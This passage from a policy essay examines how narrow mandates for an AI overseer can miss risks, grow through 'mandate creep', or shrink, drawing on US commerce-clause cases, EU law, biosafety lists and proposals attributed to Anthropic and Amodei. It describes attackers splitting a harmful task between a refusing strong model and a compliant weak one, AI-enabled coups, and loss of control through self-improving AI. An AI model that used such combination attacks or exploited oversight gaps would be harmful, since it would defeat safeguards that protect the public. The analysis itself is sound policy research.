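This division of work assumes that the worst dangers arrive as events, and the strongest objection to minimalism is that some may build up slowly instead. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count only harm from a single incident. Nearly any emergency power needs a limit like this, because an official has to have something to stop. When damage builds up slowly, the official can't point to an incident. Bostrom's "worse global warming" is an example, and in that case people can at least measure the damage.

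A second problem is that models can be more dangerous in combination. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt studied attackers who split a harmful job between two models (*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, 2024). A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weak model that rarely refuses does the rest. The pair succeeded far more often than either model alone. An overseer that tested the two models separately could correctly pass both. It could also test combinations, but 100 permitted tools make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Under the FRONTIER Act, harm involving a model and other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. If an attack needed a little help from each of ten models, every developer could argue that its model's contribution was too small to be material.

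The trigger can also miss a seizure of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation, and that soldiers and officials have often prevented it by refusing. A leader who replaced those people with obedient AI systems would no longer need their consent. Each purchase might be legal, and nobody would have to die. American definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, where much of this danger would lie. An overseer could cover part of it with a specific entry, such as a model secretly trained to serve one person's interests, but would struggle to write an entry for a government that openly buys too many ordinary models.

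Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most general version of the objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They first argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, choosing what to buy, and protesting. The other reason is that these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats them badly enough risks losing their work.

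AI could gradually remove that need. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that insists on human decisions may fall behind a faster rival. So each has a reason to hand over a little more work or authority to AI, whatever it thinks of the final result. As institutions come to need people less, people find it harder to steer them. A strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers. A state that lives on taxes from a few AI companies depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do. These losses reinforce one another, because those who gain wealth can use it to influence politics and culture in ways that protect their wealth.

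Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Making each system obey its owner would not prevent it, since the owners are replacing people. Suppose that each year AI takes on 5 per cent of the work and decisions people still handle. People's share would fall to about 60 per cent of today's after ten years and 21 per cent after thirty. No year would look much worse than the one before, so an official with an emergency power would have no obvious day to use it.

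This argument is about incentives, and nobody has observed the full process it describes. Its weakest step is probably the assumption that people lose political influence when they are no longer needed. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote and own property. So legal rights can outlast economic usefulness. But pensioners have children who work and serve as soldiers, and who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether pensioners' rights would last in a country where hardly anyone was needed.

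### Emergency powers or ordinary politics?

Defenders of a narrow mandate can accept all this and still argue that the overseer should not deal with it. Emergency powers suit dangers that have an identifiable source and leave little time to respond. No single model causes gradual disempowerment, so suspending one would not help, and the process is slow enough to leave time for elections. People also disagree about which changes are losses. One voter may welcome a quick, cheap AI judge that another sees as the end of self-government. Legislatures exist to settle such disputes, and they can use taxes, labour law, competition law and limits on what officials may delegate to a machine. If the overseer could act whenever people were losing influence, it could act on almost anything and would no longer be minimal.

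I find no way around that last point for an overseer that gives orders.

The overseer could still have a duty to publish measurements, such as the share of government decisions that people make, and leave legislators to act on them.

Ordinary politics can address these risks only if the law allows it, so the dispute over ceilings matters here. Under the 2025 moratorium, states could not have passed most of the AI laws they would need to respond. The FRONTIER Act would still let them tax automation, limit the use of AI in courts and benefit offices, and protect workers.

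But states may have these powers and be unable to use them. Suppose slow disempowerment will eventually do 10 units of harm to each of 50 states, and each state's restrictions would prevent one fiftieth of the harm everywhere. A state that acts alone loses 4 units as companies leave, and avoids only 0.2. If all 50 act together, companies have nowhere else in the country to go, so each state might lose 1 unit and avoid 10. Cooter and Siegel describe this kind of collective action problem, but here delay makes it worse because, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, voters lose influence while they wait.

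How much competition limits a state depends on what the state regulates. A developer can move its laboratory out of California, but the state's 39 million customers would remain. Competition therefore puts little pressure on rules about use, such as a requirement that a human judge decide every criminal case. California's early limits on car exhaust worked for the same reason, since they applied to cars sold in the state wherever they were made. Competition puts much more pressure on rules about development and on taxes on companies that can leave.

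Within a federation, the national legislature can deal with the risks a minimal overseer leaves alone. Congress, for example, could still tax AI companies in every state at once. Nations have no such legislature above them. If they set up only a worldwide overseer with a short list of risks, it might stop a weapon-capable model while nearly 200 governments went on competing over everything else.

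## Why do narrow mandates grow?

A worldwide overseer that stopped weapon-capable models, while governments failed to agree on everything else, would soon attract more work, because its members would have many unsolved problems and only one body that could act. European lawyers call it competence creep when a central authority's powers gradually grow beyond those its founders conferred, without an open decision to extend them. Openly extending a mandate is different, and sometimes necessary, because founders cannot foresee every danger and a fixed list will go out of date. Mandates can grow for several reasons, few of which require anyone to seek power.

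### Six ways for a mandate to grow

Rost describes three mechanisms with a superintelligent authority in mind, but all three have also affected institutions run by people. In the first, lower-level legislatures see that the centre handles one subject well and hand it others. Each transfer is democratic, but the lower levels end up with much less to decide. European governments set up the Europol Drugs Unit in 1993 to share information about drug trafficking. In 1995 they added nuclear smuggling, stolen vehicles and illegal immigration networks, and in 1996 human trafficking. Its successor, Europol, took on terrorism in 1999 and serious cross-border crime in general in 2010. The first additions came little more than a year after the unit opened, too early for it to have a long record of success, but an existing office was a convenient place to put new work.

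A crisis can also lead an authority to exceed its powers, and people tend to approve afterwards if the action succeeds. In May 1861, early in the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy by proclamation, although the Constitution gives that power to Congress. In July he told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them, and it did so in August. If an AI overseer exceeded its powers and stopped a real attack, few legislators would vote to condemn the overseer.

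Rost's third mechanism is that the boundaries between subjects are fuzzy. Suppose an overseer is allowed to act against AI models that could shut down the electricity grid. Its officials might reasonably want to know how well power companies protect their passwords, since weak passwords make a mediocre model dangerous. They could then examine the power companies' software suppliers. Each step would reduce the listed risk a little, and none would be an obvious place to stop.

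A mandate can also grow while its text stays the same, if it relies on a proxy. Suppose a rule covers every training run above a certain size, and a run of that size costs $100 million. If the price of computation falls by 30 per cent a year, the same run will cost about $2.8 million after ten years, and many universities could afford it. American export controls on fast computers had this problem in the 1990s. In 1999 Apple boasted in an advertisement that the government had classed its new desktop computer as a weapon. Officials had to keep raising the limits to avoid covering ordinary office equipment.

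Mandates also grow because information collected for one purpose is wanted by people with other purposes. In 2003 the European Union began collecting asylum seekers' fingerprints in a database called Eurodac, to work out which country should handle each claim. Since 2015 police have been able to search it when they investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. Others would want an AI overseer's files at least as much. For example, an evaluator who checks a company's model for weapon capabilities may also learn which books it was trained on, which would interest a court hearing a copyright case.

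Finally, very large stakes can justify acting on very small probabilities. Under the decision rule for blocking a model, a tiny chance of a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, costing $500 trillion, was enough to justify a block. An official can use the same arithmetic to widen the mandate. For example, an official could describe five steps by which an ordinary office chatbot leads to catastrophe, each with only a 5 per cent chance of following from the one before. The whole chain has a probability of about three in ten million (0.05⁵), but the expected loss is still about $156 million. That would be enough to justify an expensive inspection programme for office chatbots, and an imaginative official could construct a similar chain for almost any product.

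### Wheat, guns and cannabis

The United States Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1895 the Supreme Court read this power narrowly. It held that manufacturing was not commerce, so Congress could not use the power to break up a company that refined nearly all the country's sugar. By the 1930s many industries operated nationally, and the Depression affected the whole country. In 1937 the Court allowed Congress to regulate labour relations at a steel company, because a strike in one state could halt shipments to others. The edited opinion in Oregon State University's *The Commerce Clause* includes the Court's warning that Congress could not reach effects so remote that doing so would "obliterate the distinction between what is national and what is local".

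Five years later, in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court applied the power to a small dairy and poultry farm in Ohio. Congress had limited how much wheat each farmer could grow, to raise the price. The farm's owner, Roscoe Filburn, had an allotment of 11.1 acres but sowed 23. He usually sold part of his crop, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour and kept the rest for seed. The government fined him $117 for 239 extra bushels, about one part in four million of that year's national harvest. Filburn objected that Congress could not regulate wheat that never left his farm.

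The Court ruled against him unanimously. It reasoned that Congress may regulate the interstate price of wheat, and that a farmer who uses his own wheat does not need to buy any, which lowers demand and therefore the price. One farm makes no noticeable difference, but Congress may count all such farms together, and they used enough wheat to affect the price. Each step is reasonable, but the same argument covers nearly everything people do at home, because nearly all of it affects some market if enough people do it.

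Sikkenga notes in *Wickard v. Filburn*, an introduction to the case, that more than fifty years passed before the Court struck down another major federal law on these grounds. The Court did so in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the case of a San Antonio schoolboy who had broken a federal law by taking a handgun to school. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violence, which raises insurance costs, and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to "pile inference upon inference" in this way, because the same argument would let Congress regulate almost anything.

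Congress responded the following year by passing nearly the same law. The new version applied only to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, a condition that almost every gun in the country meets.

In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the same narrow majority again limited Congress's power. Congress had let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court, and had collected extensive evidence of what such violence costs the economy. The majority accepted that the costs might be real but would not let Congress justify the law by adding up the economic effects of crimes that were not themselves economic. Evidence of large harm was therefore not enough to give Congress the power to pass the law.

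The Court moved back towards Filburn in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). California allowed sick people to use cannabis, and Diane Monson grew six plants for her own treatment, which federal agents destroyed. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress could ban such plants, because they could leak into the national cannabis market and exempting them could undermine the wider federal ban. In dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that the ruling reduced *Lopez* to a "drafting guide". Congress could now reach a local activity by putting the rule inside a larger scheme, she argued, so a decision meant to restrain Congress had given it a reason to legislate more broadly.

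The Congressional Research Service's *The Power to Regulate Commerce* judges that *Lopez* and *Morrison* had a fairly modest effect. It also describes one firmer limit, set in 2012, when the Court found that the commerce power did not let Congress make people buy health insurance. But the Court upheld the requirement as a tax, which shows that closing off one power is of limited use if a central government can achieve the same result with another.

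The wheat case shows why an overseer should be careful about adding harms together. Two models that are safe separately can help an attacker in combination, so founders might want a trigger that counts their contributions jointly. That trigger would close a real gap, but it would also cover thousands of harmless models that could each contribute a little to some attack. The overseer could then supervise the whole industry without adding anything to its list.

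### The ban on tobacco advertising

The European Union has a similar power over its internal market. It may harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states. In 1998 it used this power to ban nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, even on ashtrays and parasols outside cafés. The ban's main purpose was fairly clearly to reduce smoking, but the treaty forbade the Union to harmonise national laws to protect public health.

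Germany challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice annulled it in October 2000. The judges reasoned that national laws differ on almost every subject, so if any difference could justify a Union law, the Union would have a general power to regulate the market. That would contradict the principle that it has only the powers its members gave it. A law must therefore genuinely remove an obstacle to trade or an appreciable distortion of competition, and banning advertisements on ashtrays, for example, does not make ashtrays easier to trade.

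But the judges also explained that the Union could have banned tobacco advertisements in magazines. Magazines cross borders, and one with tobacco advertisements might be legal in one country and illegal in the next, so a common rule could help the magazine trade. In 2003 the Union passed a new directive that banned tobacco advertising in the press, on the radio and online, along with tobacco sponsorship of events that crossed borders. It left advertising on posters, in cinemas and on ashtrays to the member states.

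Germany sued again, arguing that hardly any newspapers are sold abroad and that a ban covering a small town's local paper has little to do with trade. In December 2006 the Court upheld the directive. It found that national rules differed and that the press market crossed borders, and it did not require the Union to show that each newspaper was sold abroad. Once there was a real obstacle to trade, it did not matter that health had been a decisive reason for the law.

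The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill wrote in 2011 that these judgments had become a "drafting guide", the phrase O'Connor had used about *Lopez*. That is too harsh in one respect, because the Court made the Union drop the parts of the first ban that had no connection to trade, and the second ban was narrower as a result. But the Court still let the Union pursue a health policy through a market power. The EU's AI Act, which includes rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, relies mainly on the same power. The founders of an overseer could learn from this that limiting its methods may not limit its aims.

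### Which germs need special review?

The American rules on dangerous biological research are a closer match for a minimal overseer, since they depend on short lists. In 2011 scientists made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The government responded in March 2012 with a policy for research that is useful but easy to misuse. A federally supported project needed special review only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and smallpox, and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily or making a vaccine less effective.

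The mousepox experiment had the second of those effects, but the policy would not have covered it because mousepox was not on the list of agents. The list also omitted the coronavirus that causes SARS. Officials dealt with some of the missing cases separately. In October 2014 they paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 they replaced the pause with case-by-case review of work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

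In May 2024 the government merged these arrangements into one policy, to take effect a year later. The policy replaced the list of 15 agents with the federal register of "select agents", which had more than 60 entries, and added other germs that laboratories handle under high containment. It expanded the list of effects from seven to nine. It also added a second category for experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

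President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before the policy took effect. It told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this research by its effects, without listing agents. It covered any work that made an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, if the work could have "significant societal consequences". This definition could well have covered mousepox. It also left officials to decide what was significant, and within months the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including work on tuberculosis.

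In 13 years the trigger had gone from 15 named agents to any agent at all. Presidents and their officials made each change openly, and the first list had real gaps, so the growth was less like creep than it looks. A more serious criticism is that the order removed the list from the trigger, which was the part scientists could check for themselves. A biologist cannot look up whether her results will have significant consequences for society.

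### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's essay

In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its draft bill, which would let the government block a model only through a court and only for a short list of catastrophic reasons. At the end of November its chief executive published an essay whose five principles for legislation go much further. If a legislature had given an overseer the first mandate and then the second six weeks later, most people would suspect mandate creep.

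Critics disliked how narrow the draft was. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk had to be both foreseeable and imminent. The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also displace state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim found that indefensible in a field that moves so quickly, but a bill designed to prevent mandate creep would have limits like these.

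Amodei's five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. For risk assessment, companies would assess each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before release. For testing and auditing, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block releases, internal use and even training if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Embedded evaluators would have the employee-like access he had already offered to METR.

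The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered limiting how much computation companies use for research. According to Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, he now prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

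| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to block | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | Unacceptable risk to the public, or capabilities that outrun safeguards |
| Who decides | A federal court | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What it can stop | A model's release or use | Release, internal use and training |
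| AI that improves AI | Provisions on the risks of automated research | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency may lengthen |
| State safety laws | Displaces those on frontier AI | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The first argument for calling this mandate creep is that the wait no longer depends on a defined harm. It can apply when nobody is in imminent danger, and the term "unacceptable risk" doesn't specify which harms count. Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as something close to a licence to train, which would turn a minimal overseer into a licensing body. The boundary of self-improvement is also unclear. Amodei himself describes it as a broad spectrum, from models writing routine data-filtering code, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors without human understanding. An agency would have to decide where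 on that spectrum routine coding help becomes self-improvement.

The wait could also grow because a short one may not achieve its purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that gaining even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a 60-day wait in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, the wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was nearly as good. If the delay rose in proportion to the wait, gaining a full year would require a wait of about 174 days, and gaining two years would require 348. An agency that took the aim seriously and had the power to lengthen the wait would therefore have good reason to triple or quadruple it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting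 to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a similarly modest effect from the 60-to-90-day wait and already recommends a longer one.

There may also be a commercial motive, since a company that already has a strong model might welcome a rule that slows its rivals. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules to hold back competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, Anthropic through his November essay.

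On the other reading, the October draft described the danger badly and the November essay describes it better. A model could help build its successor entirely inside the company, months before anyone considered releasing it. Nobody would be in imminent danger at first, and by the time somebody was, the successor might be beyond human control. There was also new evidence, since METR had found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026).

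The dates also weaken the claim that the mandate grew in six weeks. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, before the draft leaked, and Hashim says the draft itself included ways to handle the risks of automated research. Most importantly, nobody has enacted either proposal. Amodei publicly asked legislators for a new power, whereas mandate creep happens without an open decision.

The two readings fit different parts of the plan. The waiting period applies to an activity that an inspector could look for, like the uranium enrichment named in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and it serves the original purpose of preventing a loss of control. It belongs on a minimal overseer's list if the evidence about self-improvement holds up, although a fixed maximum would make it safer. The power to block any "unacceptable" risk has no such boundary. Lifland supports that power but doubts that anyone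 can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of assessing risk is so weak. That is a fair reason to trust the government's judgement over the companies', but a general regulator would justify itself the same way.

### Mandates that shrink

Worries about creep can hide the opposite problem, an overseer that slowly stops doing its job. The speed limit is already an example. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei, its chief executive, recommended for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to competition and to investors who want new models. Even a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days in Gould and Bostock's model. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, but because Anthropic sets its own limit, it can also shorten it.

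Thresholds can loosen when rivals ignore them. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, and to disclose publicly that it is relaxing them. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

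Officials also miss deadlines. President Trump's biosafety order set a 120-day deadline for a new policy, but officials had not issued one when the deadline passed in early September 2025. Laboratories therefore had a broad suspension and no detailed rules on what it covered. An overseer in this position can cause both false alarms and misses, because cautious scientists stop harmless work while others wait to see whether anyone will enforce the order.

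Some powers go unused from the start. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member did so in the first 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments feared that an inspection might find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused would demand one in return. After enough years, using such a power for the first time would look hostile.

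A legislature can also let a mandate lapse. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress worried that terrorists might steal or blow up industrial chemicals, and it later created a programme that required security measures at plants that held large amounts of listed chemicals. The programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Its legal authority expired in July 2023 because the Senate did not renew it in time, and federal inspectors could no longer make the plants comply.

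Success makes this kind of neglect more likely. Suppose that without an overseer there would be a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that the overseer prevents every one. After 20 years without a catastrophe, critics will ask what the overseer is for. Its record would be weak evidence that it works, because there was an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of the same result without it. The public would have almost no way of telling a perfect overseer from a useless one, but would see the cost of running one in the budget every year.

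### How to tell creep from updating

A good mandate has to change sometimes, so growth alone is weak evidence of creep. It matters more who made the decision. When Americans wanted a national ban on alcohol, they amended the Constitution in 1919 to allow it, and in 1933 they amended it again to end the ban. Congress banned cannabis nationally in 1970 under its commerce power, and nobody proposed an amendment. The alcohol ban was arguably the worse policy, but it was not creep, because people openly decided to give the federal government a new power and could see how to take it back.

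As a second test, founders can ask whether their purpose would have led them to include the new item had they known the new fact. The officials who wrote the 2012 biosafety list were trying to prevent epidemics, so they would presumably have included coronaviruses had they foreseen the 2020 pandemic. But governments that created a common market to increase trade, and expressly kept health laws for themselves, did not leave out smoking by oversight. Amodei's waiting period does well on this test if self-improving AI could cause the loss of control that the October draft already listed, but it would do badly if an agency used it to protect jobs from automation, however good that cause.

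An overseer that updates on evidence should sometimes find that a listed danger was exaggerated, remove it from the list, and so give up a power. In early 2025, for example, officials removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, from the select agent register, partly because the controls were holding back vaccine research. If additions and removals were equally likely, ten additions in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, so this would be strong evidence of bias in a field where dangers come and go. Such a run is weaker evidence in AI, where the dangers are increasing. If four in five changes ought to be additions, an honest overseer would still make ten additions in a row about 11 per cent of the time.

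## What keeps a narrow mandate narrow?

Repeated additions to an overseer's list may show that its mandate is growing, but somebody also needs the power to stop the growth. Founders can give that power to lower-level parliaments or to judges. They can also write limits that take effect automatically, such as an expiry date. Federations have tried all of these, and each works against some causes of growth better than others.

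### Yellow cards

The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, gave the European Union's national parliaments an early warning system. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, sends each draft to the parliaments, and they have eight weeks to object that it breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two. If objections reach a third of all votes (a "yellow card"), the Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it unchanged if it gives reasons. If objections exceed half the votes (an "orange card") and the Commission persists, the European Parliament or the national governments can stop the draft, but the national parliaments can't.

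The system is meant to guard against a mandate growing simply because expanding it is convenient, as happened when governments kept adding crimes to the remit of Europol's drugs unit. It gives someone at a lower level a chance to examine each transfer of power before it happens.

The first yellow card came in 2012, in a dispute about strikes. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on a Finnish union's threat to strike over a ferry company's plan to move a ship to the Estonian register, and on Swedish unions' blockade of a Latvian builder's site. It recognised a right to strike, but held that strikes hindering cross-border business must be justified and proportionate. The rulings alarmed trade unions. In March 2012 the Commission proposed a regulation, known as Monti II after the former commissioner Mario Monti, under which anyone exercising the right to strike or the freedom to do business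 would have to respect the other. Goldoni (2014), in *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation*, doubts that this would have clarified much, since it largely repeated the court's rulings.

The treaty excludes the right to strike from the Union's powers over social policy. The Commission therefore relied on the treaty's flexibility clause, which lets national governments act without a specific power if they all agree and the European Parliament consents.

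Twelve national parliaments objected in time, casting 19 votes when the threshold was 18. Seven had a single chamber and cast two votes each, and one chamber from each of the other five cast one vote. According to Cooper's *A yellow card for the striker*, several parliaments joined in to reach the threshold before the deadline. The Danish parliament argued that Denmark's own way of settling labour disputes worked well. The British House of Commons saw no evidence that the EU needed to act.

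The Commission dropped the proposal in September, as Fox reported in *EU anti-strike rules sink as parliaments wield Lisbon powers*. The Commission denied any breach of subsidiarity and said the proposal lacked political support among the governments. That may well have been true, because a single government could have blocked it under the flexibility clause. The yellow card perhaps only hastened the proposal's defeat.

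In *'Yellow card, but no foul'*, Fabbrini and Granat (2013) agreed with the Commission that the proposal did not breach subsidiarity. They criticised the parliaments for objecting mostly to the policy and its legal basis, when the system allowed them to object only that the EU was the wrong level to act. Goldoni replies that there is little point in asking politicians to conduct a review this narrow.

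The parliaments had noticed that the Commission was entering a field the treaty had closed to it. But that is an objection about conferred powers, which the early warning system does not allow. The founders of a minimal overseer could avoid this by letting lower levels object that a matter is not on the list. Whether a matter is on the list is a simpler question than whether the centre would handle it better.

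Since 2012 the yellow card has achieved very little. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts three yellow cards since 2009 and no orange cards. The second, in 2013, was against a European public prosecutor's office. The Commission kept its proposal, and 20 states later set up the office without the rest. The third, against new rules for workers posted abroad, had no effect. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) records only 14 objections in 2024, six of them from Sweden, and no more than three to any one proposal. Höpner (2016) studied Monti II and concluded that people had hoped for far too much from the procedure.

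National parliaments partly blame the short deadline, and have asked to extend it to ten weeks and lower the threshold to a quarter. The Commission opposes the lower threshold, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

The system also does nothing to stop a mandate from growing in a crisis. It covers only proposed legislation, and a separate emergency clause lets national governments adopt measures that do not count as legislation. The European Parliament objected in 2025 when the Commission chose that clause for its €800 billion rearmament plan. This kind of review would likewise not cover an overseer's urgent orders.

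### What judges will and won't enforce

The Court of Justice appears never to have annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity, although the principle has been in the treaties since 1993. In *Conclusioni dell'avvocata generale*, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta (2026), an adviser to the court, notes that the judges have mostly relied on the circular argument from the bank deposits case, that only the EU can harmonise national rules. She agrees with scholars who think this argument leaves judicial review with no real content. She would make legislators explain what the harmonisation is for and why that purpose needs the EU.

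Even so, Ćapeta advised the court to reject the challenge before it. Members of the French National Assembly wanted to annul a law that makes states share responsibility for asylum seekers. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) describes it as the first such case by a national parliament. She thought only one of its five claims was about subsidiarity. The judges had not yet ruled when she gave her opinion in June 2026. A record like this probably discourages challenges, and the European Parliament has warned that states may be reluctant to sue.

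The court is stricter about evidence. In October 2024 it annulled a rule that lorries working internationally must return to their home country every eight weeks. Legislators had added the rule during negotiations and could not show what information they had based it on, so the judges did not need to decide whether it was too burdensome. This is a promising model for an overseer, because a judge who doesn't know virology can still check whether officials had evidence before they acted.

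Judges are less likely to strike down a measure that has a proper aim and very wide effects. In November 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU dismissed seven Polish challenges to EU climate laws. Poland argued that the laws needed every government's consent because they were mainly about tax or greatly affected its energy supply. According to the court's *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026), the judges looked at each law's aim and content and refused to consider its likely effects, because predicting them is speculative. An overseer could nearly always name preventing a catastrophe as its aim, so under this approach it could reorganise much of an industry and still win in court.

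### Germany's necessity clause

German judges did enforce a limit of this kind after legislators rewrote it. The 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, let the federal parliament legislate in fields it shared with the states if there was a "need" for a federal rule. The Federal Constitutional Court let the parliament decide when there was a need, and the parliament found one in most of the shared fields.

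In 1994, two-thirds majorities in both federal chambers tightened the clause, Article 72(2). A federal law now had to be "necessary" to create equivalent living conditions across the country, or to preserve legal or economic unity in the national interest. State governments and parliaments also gained the right to ask the court whether a law met this test.

The court first applied the new wording strictly in 2002, in a case about the training of nurses for the elderly. It held that it would itself check whether a federal law was necessary. Differences in living conditions could justify one only if the states had drifted apart, or were about to, far enough to damage the country's social fabric. The court upheld most of the nursing law, but in 2004 it struck down a federal offence of breeding or selling dangerous dogs, and in January 2005 a federal ban on university tuition fees. Seven states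 then introduced general fees. All of them had abolished the fees by 2014 without a federal ban, mostly after elections or public campaigns.

Federal legislators could no longer be sure which of their laws would stand. In 2006 they amended the constitution again and exempted most of the shared fields from the necessity test. In return the states gained full control of some fields and the right to depart from federal law in others. The test still applies in ten fields, and the court enforces it. In 2015 the court struck down a federal allowance of €150 a month for parents who did not use public childcare for their toddlers.

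Strict judicial review therefore lasted about four years in most fields before politicians negotiated an end to it. But they had to do so openly, with two-thirds majorities, and give the states something in return. This was much better than the slow growth of federal power under the old clause. However, Germany doesn't apply the necessity test to the powers that most resemble an overseer's. The 2006 reform made nuclear energy an exclusive federal field and gave the federal police a role in preventing international terrorism, and the test doesn't apply to exclusive powers.

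### Who has the last word?

A court's ruling on the limits of power is useful only if both levels of government accept it. In 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds to raise inflation, and by late 2019 it held more than €2 trillion of them. The ECB is responsible for monetary policy, while economic policy belongs mainly to the member states. A group of Germans complained to their Constitutional Court that the purchases went beyond monetary policy. The German judges referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which approved the purchases in December 2018.

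On 5 May 2020 the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling. It held that the ECB had not shown that it weighed its monetary aim against the programme's effects on savers, house prices and much else. It also held that the Court of Justice had exceeded its own powers by reviewing the ECB so leniently. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that the programme was proportionate.

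The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the Commission began proceedings against Germany and closed them after the German government formally affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

The German judges had good reason to be suspicious. If the centre's own court always has the final say, the centre judges its own limits, and the record on subsidiarity is not encouraging. But giving every member's court the final say is worse for an overseer. If 27 national courts each have an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a valid order, there is a 42 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁷) that at least one will, and a dangerous laboratory could move to that country.

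Defiance can also spread. Poland's prime minister welcomed the German judgment, and in 2021 Poland's Constitutional Court rejected parts of EU law in much broader terms than the German court had used. IEU Monitoring's *EU Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-448/23* (2025) reports that another adviser to the Court of Justice called the Polish court's position an "unprecedented revolt".

A separate body with judges from both levels could rule on boundaries. After the German judgment, the legal scholars Daniel Sarmiento and Joseph Weiler proposed a chamber of European and national judges for such disputes. Belgium had created something similar in the 1980s, a Court of Arbitration to police the division of powers between the national government and the new regions and language communities. Half of its 12 judges were Dutch speakers and half French speakers, so neither group could easily dismiss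 it as the other side's court. But within five years of the court's opening, legislators had expanded its mandate to include equality and education rights, and it is now a general constitutional court.

Such a body would decide what the overseer's list covers, while an ordinary judge could check individual orders, as in Anthropic's draft bill. The body would be the best defence against the mandate growing through vague boundaries, as long as someone had the right and the motive to bring cases to it.

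### Lists, locks and expiry dates

A closed list, one that officials may not extend by analogy, also helps with fuzzy boundaries, but a vague entry such as "other serious cyber capabilities" would reopen it. The founders need a rule for amending the list. If all 27 members must agree to an addition, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, it will pass only about a quarter of the time.

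Unanimity still does not prevent growth that every government wants. In the 1970s the European treaties did not mention the environment, but governments used an earlier version of the flexibility clause to pass environmental laws, including one to protect wild birds in 1979. Since 2009 the German government has also needed its parliament to pass a law before it can vote to use the clause, so a minister has to defend a new European power at home before agreeing to it in Brussels.

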